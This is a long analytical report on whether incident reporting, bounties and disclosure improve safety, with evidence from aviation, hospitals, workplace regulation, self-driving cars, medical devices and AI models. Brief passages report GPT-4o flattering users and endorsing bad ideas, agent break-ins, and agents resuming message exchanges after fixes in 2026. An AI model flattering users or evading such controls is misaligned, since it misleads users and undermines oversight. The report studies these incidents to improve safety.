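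Harm to groups is a more fundamental difficulty because no single prompt can show it, but a bounty can ask for evidence of a pattern. Twitter's winner provided such evidence by comparing altered versions of the same face, and the $500 reward at DEF CON was for systematic failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a Singaporean government challenge to find cultural bias across nine countries and languages. People who know a culture can recognise a stereotype that a developer elsewhere would miss.

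Such contests need judges with the same range of knowledge. McGregor and colleagues could assess every report at DEF CON partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. The researchers advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use, such as medical advice, to consider prohibiting that use. Even with the right judges, a contest that lasts a weekend or a month can't find harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

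## Evidence from aviation, medicine and other fields on whether reporting improves safety

Incident reports and bounties produce information, which prevents harm only if somebody uses it. AI reporting is too new to have a long record, but researchers have studied how well reporting works in aviation and medicine, and economists have studied laws that force companies to reveal bad news. Reporting could reduce harm in three ways:

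- **Learning from causes:** someone works out why an event happened and changes the equipment, the training or the rules.
- **Pressure from publicity:** a company takes more care because customers, investors or workers will hear about its failures.
- **Faster response:** a warning reaches other people exposed to the same danger before it hurts them.

The best studies concern publicity. The evidence on learning is plentiful but mostly weak, and the evidence on faster response consists largely of examples.

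### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

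The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. The FAA had also agreed to offer pilots immunity, so NASA's neutrality may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is good evidence that people are more willing to report to someone who can't punish them.

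According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. This protects the reporter well, but it prevents anyone from asking them further questions later.

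If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an anonymized alert to whoever can fix it, but can't order them to do so. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter for pilots.

The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

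1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The immunity excludes accidents, so it mostly covers mistakes that hurt nobody, and a pilot who has caused a crash can't avoid a penalty by reporting it.

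### Why falling accident rates do not settle the question

Flying has become much safer since 1976, and NASA credits its incident reporting system with helping to bring about several improvements. They include training crews to work as a team, a 1981 rule to limit distractions for pilots at critical moments, and equipment that warns of collisions. Reports plausibly contributed to these changes by helping people learn what causes incidents. But engines, navigation, simulators and weather forecasts also improved over the same period, so accident rates might have fallen a lot without the reports.

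Researchers would need similar airlines without the system to measure its effect, but NASA accepted reports from the whole country from the start. Britain opened a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, but comparing countries wouldn't help much because their airlines fly many of the same aircraft and can learn from American reports. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

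A more modest test is to look for warnings before a particular accident and see what people did with them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other during 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

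According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA could have used at any time. The Washington Examiner reports that FAA staff had largely reviewed events one at a time, to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in the probable cause of the accident.

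In 1974 the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Half a century later the regulator failed to properly analyse the thousands of warnings it had. One accident can't show that the system fails in general, because nobody investigates the collisions that reports prevent. But it does show that a large, mature reporting system can hold clear evidence of a danger without reducing the danger.

### What hospital studies have found

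Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and researchers have studied its results much more closely in hospitals than in aviation. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from a search covering 1999 to March 2014. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what changed after reporting.

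The eight comparisons gave no firm evidence that reporting works better than the alternatives. In one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that researchers found in patients' medical records. In an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors encouraged reporting during ward rounds, staff reported more preventable incidents than a review of medical records found, and reporting cost much less. The reports also covered near misses and faulty equipment that the records left out, but they missed infections and untreated pain that the records showed.

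Among the other 35 studies, Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reports often led to new checklists, training or labels, but found little evidence that patients came to less harm. Some hospitals did report improvements. One began having two people check medicines before dispensing them, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales changed its staffing after reports showed when violence peaked, and the number of reported incidents fell over two years.

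Most of these results are weak evidence. A difference of about four errors a year could easily be due to chance if the hospital counted errors for only a few years. In the Welsh case, the measure of success was the number of reports, which would also have fallen if staff had tired of filing them. Many studies described improvements within a single department and had no comparison group. Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for their relevance and did not screen them with a standard quality checklist, so even their cautious conclusion may be a little too favourable.

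Reporting also takes a lot of time. One estimate is that filling in incident forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A modest benefit might not justify that time if the same staff could have spent it treating patients.

### How much harm the reports miss

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) used a better method to measure how much harm incident reporting catches. Reviewers identified harm from the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, so their count didn't depend on anyone having reported it. They then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events.

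HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that staff had reported only 14 per cent of harmful events, although all 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system. Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't seen 62 per cent of all events as something to report, and that another 25 per cent were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. By their account, fear of blame doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

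The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table also includes figures from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*.

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
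|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients harmed in hospital | 27% | 25% |
| Harmful events captured | 14% | 35%, with another 16% unclear |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

By these figures, fewer than two in a hundred harmful events in 2008 led to a report that prompted a hospital to change a policy. The share was perhaps eight in a hundred in 2018, but the later study counted any safety improvement, including staff training. It also counted events that hospitals had found by means other than reports, mostly by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so we can infer little from the higher capture rate about whether staff had become more willing to report.

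The overall rate of harm fell only from 27 to 25 per cent. That could be chance, because the 2018 sample of 770 patients has a margin of error of about three percentage points. This is discouraging after ten years in which nearly every hospital collected reports. The reports may still have helped if patients were sicker in 2018 and harm would otherwise have risen. Reviewers judged that more than half of the harmful events in 2018 were not preventable, so no reporting system could have brought the rate close to zero.

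### Collecting too much and investigating too little

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines had investigated serious accidents for decades before they built reporting systems, and they use reports mainly to decide what to investigate next. Hospitals built databases without a similar tradition of investigation. "We collect too much and do too little," he writes. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the NHS's national database were patient falls, and an additional report of an ordinary fall rarely teaches anyone anything.

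He recommends narrowing the criteria to serious, unusual or surprising events, with a catch-all category for anything else that worries staff. He also wants an independent team to receive the reports, because line managers may filter out bad news or punish the person who brings it. He thinks reports can be short and even inaccurate, since the investigation will supply the details.

Macrae's argument fits the inspector general's figures, but he bases it more on his knowledge of both industries than on a test of his proposals. He also advised NHS bodies and sat on the advisory group for a new national investigator that he recommends in the article. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a 2025 study, is consistent with his argument. It cites earlier work in which only 3 per cent of reports ended with written recommendations for avoiding a repeat.

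England has since adopted several of these ideas. The independent investigator began work in 2017 and gained legal powers in 2023, including protection for what staff tell it. The NHS also replaced its national incident database with Learn from Patient Safety Events. A framework the NHS introduced in 2022 gives hospitals more freedom to investigate the incidents they expect to learn most from. Previously, the severity of the harm largely determined which incidents they investigated. Most hospitals moved to the new framework at around the same time, so it will be hard to find a fair comparison group for measuring its effect on patients.

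### Why more reports can mean a safer organisation

Suppose staff on one hospital ward make 100 errors a month and report five, while staff on another make 60 and report 30. The second ward has fewer errors but six times as many reports. It will probably also improve faster, because its managers know of half its errors, while the first ward's managers know of only one in twenty.

*Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, calls monthly counts of incident reports largely uninformative, except as a measure of how willing staff are to report. Managers who treat a high count as a failure can do harm. Before the collision in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner, management "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", and staff feared retaliation.

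An increase in reports is not always good news, either. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed receiving more than 100,000 reports in 2023. But NASA's briefing shows slightly more reports in 2019, and a low of 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Much of the rise since 2020 probably came from air traffic returning to normal.

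Macrae adds that repeated reports of the same problem suggest a good reporting culture and a poor learning culture. A rising number of reports is most encouraging if a growing share concern near misses and new problems, and if an independent measure of harm, such as a review of medical records, is stable or falling.

### Does publicity make companies safer?

Economists have found good natural experiments on publicity. The cleanest began in 2009, when the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started issuing a press release whenever a workplace's fines for safety violations reached a threshold. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the threshold was $40,000 and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

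In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how workplaces responded when OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a press release about a neighbour's fine. OSHA issued press releases only for fines above about $40,000, so Johnson compared the effects of fines just above and just below that cutoff, where the fined workplaces were probably similar. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied with the rules much better, and their workers suffered fewer injuries. The American Economic Association, which published the study, puts the reduction in violations at 73 per cent for other companies within about three miles. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

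Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied a US law that required mine owners registered with the financial regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the law only drew more attention to them. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent relative to mines whose owners didn't file such reports, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. However, productivity at the affected mines also fell.

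The injury figure may be unreliable because mine operators report injuries themselves, and an owner who dislikes publicity might report fewer. The fall in citations makes this less worrying, because government inspectors write those. Changes in stock prices and mutual fund holdings also suggest that investors were paying more attention to safety.

The evidence is less convincing for laws that make companies tell people about data breaches. American states passed these laws at different times. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used this variation and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier draft, which Schneier discussed in his column *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, used fewer years of data and estimated a reduction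 of only 2 per cent.

The true effect could be larger, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to spot identity theft and complain about it, which would raise complaints in states with a law. It could also be smaller, since state laws differ and other things changed at the same time. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, points out that some states also require companies to notify regulators, and that states differ on how likely harm must be before notice is required. An average across all the laws may hide some that work well and others that do nothing. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

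The three cases differ in who found the problem. Government inspectors found the violations that OSHA publicised and wrote the mines' citations, but a company has to detect and announce its own data breaches. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that organisations with weak security may not notice a breach. Publicity therefore seems to work best when someone other than the company can discover the problem. The results also don't carry over to a confidential system like NASA's, because most pilots would probably stop sending reports if the FAA publicised their mistakes.

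### Faster response

A fast warning might have prevented the crash of Flight 514. The other airline's near miss came six weeks earlier. NASA's analysts now read reports within five working days, and at that pace an alert could have gone out about a month before the crash. It would have saved lives only if other airlines had passed it on and the crew had remembered it.

NASA's briefing gives more recent examples. After one alert, an FAA office confirmed that two charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near Chicago, and said it expected to have them corrected by October 2023. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots might not see in bad weather. Alerts do get problems fixed, but NASA doesn't estimate how much later the repairs would have happened without the reports, or whether anyone would have been hurt in the meantime.

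Breach notification may also work partly by warning people early enough to freeze their credit before a thief uses their details. Romanosky and colleagues' estimate doesn't separate this effect from the effect of publicity on companies' security. A better test of whether speed matters would compare people or organisations that happened to learn of the same danger at different times, such as airlines that received an alert before or after a holiday. None of the major studies of aviation, hospitals or disclosure makes this comparison.

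### When reporting worked, and what it depended on

**Protection from punishment.** Aviation's system received reports once pilots could send them to a neutral agency and keep their licences. This suits an industry of licensed individuals, who know about their own mistakes and could lose their careers over them. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want the lessons from reports, because they are on board when an aircraft crashes. The waiver does little harm to others, since it excludes accidents. Safe harbours for AI developers are so contentious because a company seeking protection may already have harmed somebody.

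People need a clear idea of what to report. American hospital staff failed to report most harm, largely because they didn't think it was reportable, and Stavropoulou and colleagues conclude that explicit criteria would help. Any industry can write a list of reportable events and revise it when new kinds of failure appear.

Reporting systems need people who can investigate reports and act on them. NASA's analysts are specialists, but they rely on others to fix problems, and the system failed in Washington when the FAA didn't act. In hospitals, Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting worked better when clinical teams ran it themselves, since they could change their own routines. Macrae prefers an independent team. An independent body could investigate the worst cases while local staff handle the rest. Aviation had decades of experience with investigations before NASA's system began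 in 1976, whereas a newer industry would have to gain that experience while already receiving reports.

Pilots share equipment and rules, so correcting one chart protects everyone who uses it. Hospitals have different layouts, staff and routines, so a fix that works on one ward may not work on the next. This probably helps explain why hospitals' successes have tended to stay local. AI is closer to aviation in this respect when thousands of customers use the same model, because the developer can fix it for all of them at once, but closer to medicine when the problem lies in how each customer has set up the model.

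**Publicity needs an outside source of facts and an audience that cares.** OSHA and the mine regulator employ inspectors who visit sites and record violations in a standard way. Local workers could respond to the press releases, and investors to the financial reports. An industry without inspectors relies much more on what companies choose to detect and disclose, and the breach notification studies suggest that the benefits are smaller and harder to measure in that case.

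## Evidence from AI systems on whether incident data improves safety

American regulators collect thousands of mandatory reports a year about AI in cars and medical devices. They can also investigate the products themselves, so they don't rely only on what companies disclose. Their records include clear cases in which incident data led a company to change its product, but there is much less evidence that these changes made anyone safer.

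### Crash reports on automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered listed companies to report certain crashes. The order covers *automated driving systems*, such as robotaxis, which do all the driving. It also covers *driver assistance systems*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person stays alert. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

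NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills or hospitalises someone, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Robotaxi operators report less serious crashes monthly, but can now leave out those in which another vehicle hit theirs and caused little property damage. The changes reduced paperwork, but totals from before and after them can't be reliably compared.

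The scheme takes companies fairly little time. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year from about 110 companies, including some 3,700 first reports on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours on them, the equivalent of about ten full-time jobs across the industry.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed for comparing technologies. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company whose cars send back data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The charts NHTSA has published, with data to 15 May 2026, therefore can't show whether automated driving is getting safer.

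Outsiders also see less than the regulator does, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. An independent engineer would want these details first. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises this problem in connection with deaths in which Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reportedly on.

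### From incident to recall

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to *recall* them, which for software usually means sending an update. Five recent cases can be followed from the first warning to what happened after the fix.

| Problem | First warning | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers misusing Tesla's Autopilot | Crashes | Recall, December 2023 | NHTSA could not find a difference in the warnings to drivers |
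| Tesla's FSD in fog and glare | Four crashes | Software update | NHTSA escalated its investigation in March 2026 |
| Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses | Television report, September 2025 | Update in November 2025, recall in December | Most known violations came after the update |
| Waymo robotaxi entering a flooded road | One incident, 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day, then a recall | No outside check reported |
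| Waymo robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes | 13 incidents | Freeway pause and recall, by June 2026 | California ban and another recall, November 2026 |

IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation but set aside more than half because there was too little data, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant. From the rest, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot.

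NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Fortune (2024), investigators could not find a difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The crash data helped identify a defect and force a recall, but the recall may have changed little on the road.

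The FSD case is similar. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes four initial crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla updated the software that detects poor camera visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes then under review. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to under-report such crashes, so there may be others that the update would not have affected.

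Crash reports could not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, because passing a bus without hitting anything isn't a crash. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) traces the investigation to an Atlanta television station's video. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations, including one while a child was still in the road. Even after this case, NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require companies to report near misses, saying this would increase their burden.

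Waymo said its November 2025 update made its self-driving cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was examining whether the update had fixed the problem, because most of the school bus violations came after it.

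The rise in violations after the update doesn't prove that the update had no effect. The period after it was much longer than the few months of school before it, and more people were watching for violations, so the rate per encounter with a school bus could have fallen while the count rose. Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026 is also weak evidence, because those months include the summer holidays and police don't see every violation.

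The response to the flood case was much faster. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident and started a recall four days later. Waymo owns the whole fleet of nearly 3,800 vehicles, so it didn't have to wait for customers to act.

A quick response doesn't guarantee a lasting fix, though. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem of closed construction zones. Its cars were back on freeways by November, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that more cars entered construction zones. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

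These cases are good evidence that incidents lead to changes and that somebody outside the company needs to check them, but they provide little evidence of how many injuries reporting prevents. Independent analyses cited by NPR support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But Waymo has its own driving data and strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, so it might have become almost as safe without the reporting order.

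### Medical devices

Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 FDA reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues caution that the makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting.

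Many reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32 per cent had no date, and 73 per cent didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general. The labels were unreliable too. Two reports concerned deaths, but neither reporter thought the device was responsible. In another case, the maker traced a false negative on a patient's heart test to a human analyst.

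Better forms would fix some of this, but individual reports would still miss errors that appear only across many patients. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 per cent chance of a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The device badly overestimates the risk, but a doctor who sees one patient has nothing to report, because an 80 per cent chance allows for some healthy patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to their training data and to how hospitals use their devices.

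Even a sharp rise in reports can be hard to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examines TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the maker added AI in 2021.

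Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that the system was in use. The reports are a good reason to investigate, but resolving the dispute would also require the number of operations and a review of each case.

Most reports about AI devices may not concern the AI. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA has also been losing the expertise needed to read these reports. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit for such devices left in early 2025.

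Recall records suggest that many defects come to light through channels other than incident reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. Only 14 of the recalled devices had a matching report in the FDA's database. Another seven appeared only in safety notices on European regulators' websites, and 22 appeared in neither source. Ren and colleagues matched records by name, so they may have missed some matches.

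Of the devices that appeared in at least one source, 27 per cent had been recalled, against just under 3 per cent of those that appeared in none. This is consistent with reports prompting recalls, but a recall can also prompt people to file reports. The analysis counted any report up to August 2024 without establishing which came first.

A recall does not mean that the problem is over. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 108 of these recalls were still unresolved when the study ended. Recall data also leave out many changes. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a finding that 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. Some of those updates may have prevented harm without being recorded as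 recalls. None of these studies compared rates of patient harm before and after a fix.

### Whether incident records change how developers think

An incident database could also help by making developers more careful before anything goes wrong. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool built on this idea. When someone writes instructions for an AI application, the tool compares the text with news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays an alert if any are similar. The user can then read the reports, along with possible uses and harms that a language model suggests.

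The study recruited 42 Google staff, mostly engineers and product managers. They first listed possible harms from an AI email summariser. Fourteen then practised on another application with the full tool, 14 with a simpler version and 14 with a written guide. Finally, participants listed harms from an article summariser without help.

| Aid used in practice | Average change in harms listed afterwards |
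|---|---|
| Full tool | +2.42 |
| Simpler version | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The increase is large for a short session, but experts rated the additional harms as no more likely or severe on average. Those ratings are rough, since the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

The study also can't separate the effect of real incidents from that of the AI-generated suggestions, because each version of the tool included both. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some found the articles irrelevant to their application, and others didn't want to spend time reading them. Several also complained that the tool warned them about harms without helping them address those harms.

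Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) had students on an AI ethics course explore the AI Incident Database, and found that it gave them a better sense of how serious AI harms are and made them feel more urgency about preventing them. Neither this study nor the previous one checked whether participants went on to build safer products. A more useful test would be to give the database to half the teams in a company and later compare how many known types of failure remained in the two groups' releases.

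### Changes to general-purpose models

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting much like CSET's, with the compulsory part limited at first to a narrow set of severe events. This is a sensible way to learn about problems, but most of the evidence so far on whether developers then fix them comes from the developers themselves.

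One of the clearest examples is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. It made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The following week, the company explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests and a trial with users looked good. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

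Withdrawing the April update reliably removed that version, but the effect of OpenAI's new release process is harder to judge. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. This was outside evidence that the general problem remained. The tests didn't measure whether OpenAI's new process would have caught the April update, or whether other developers had added similar tests because of that incident.

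Developers also changed their practices after the agent incidents of 2026. Anthropic banned live internet access in its internal evaluations, which eliminates one route to harm if the connection is actually closed. Its blocking measures are less certain to work, because the company tested them on cases it already knew.

Agents were soon exchanging messages again using OpenAI's fresh copy of its server software, which shows the risk of relying on untested fixes. The outside investigators did not assess the fixes OpenAI planned afterwards.

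Some evidence suggests that developers learn from each other's incidents. Anthropic's break-ins became public within ten days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and that announcement may have prompted the search that found them. But the testing company Irregular also contacted developers in late July, so the timing alone doesn't establish whether one developer learned from another.

### Why proof takes so many incidents

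Suppose a developer changes a system after a series of incidents, and people use it as much after the change as before. If the change does nothing, each incident is equally likely to occur before or after it, so about half should occur after. If the change halves the incident rate, about a third should.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the halving, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the total number of incidents N has to be about:

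N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. On average, 45 of the 68 incidents would come before the change and 23 after. Smaller improvements take far more data to detect, and a fall of a quarter would need about 380 incidents.

Few of the problems described here have produced that many incidents. Waymo's first freeway recall followed 13. If an equal amount of driving after a fix had produced only six, that would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time even if the fix had no effect.

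For an AI model, waiting for more data may not help. If a certain kind of incident happens three times a month, collecting 45 takes 15 months, and the period after the change has to be just as long. Developers release new models every few months, and each one alters many behaviours at once. The incidents counted over those 30 months would come from several models, and nobody could tell which change had made the difference.

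Growing use and publicity distort before-and-after comparisons, just as they distort the yearly totals in public databases. Chance also distorts these comparisons, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better even if they did nothing.

Near misses would provide more data. If they happen ten times as often as harm, researchers could collect 68 events in a tenth of the time. This works only if near misses and harm have the same causes. Otherwise, a fix might stop many trivial failures and leave the dangerous ones. Bounties partly avoid the problem of growing use because organisers can count attempts, as in Anthropic's tests of successive filters, but paid attackers behave differently from ordinary users.

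### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would compare organisations that face the same danger at the same time, some with the incident data and some without it. There are too few leading developers to divide into two groups, but thousands of companies run agents built on the same few models, so a study could compare those companies instead.

Several hundred of these companies could agree to receive alerts from an independent body, each describing a recent incident and how to check for the same weakness. A random half of the companies would get the alert at once, and the rest would get it 60 days later. Reviewers who didn't know which company was in which group would then search all the companies' logs for similar incidents, using one definition, and count them per million tasks.

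Both groups would have the same model updates and news coverage, so neither the updates nor the coverage could explain a difference between the groups. If the groups used the agents equally, the earlier calculation would apply, and 68 incidents across both groups would be enough to detect a halving. The study would need more incidents if a few careless companies caused most of them. Searching the logs matters as much as the random choice, because companies that had just received an alert might notice and report more incidents even if they had fewer.

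Researchers could also run a trial with developers that randomises flaws instead of companies. Developers would get the details of a random half of a set of newly reported flaws immediately, and the rest after 60 days. Just before the delayed details were sent, testers would try unpublished variations of every flaw on each developer's current model. If 60 per cent of the delayed flaws still worked, compared with 40 per cent of those shared immediately, about 97 flaws in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

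Delaying a warning about an immediate danger would be unethical, so both studies would have to leave out the most serious cases. Because fast alerts would probably do the most good in those cases, the results might underestimate the value of reporting. Some companies would also pass alerts on to others in the delayed group, which would further reduce the measured difference between the groups.
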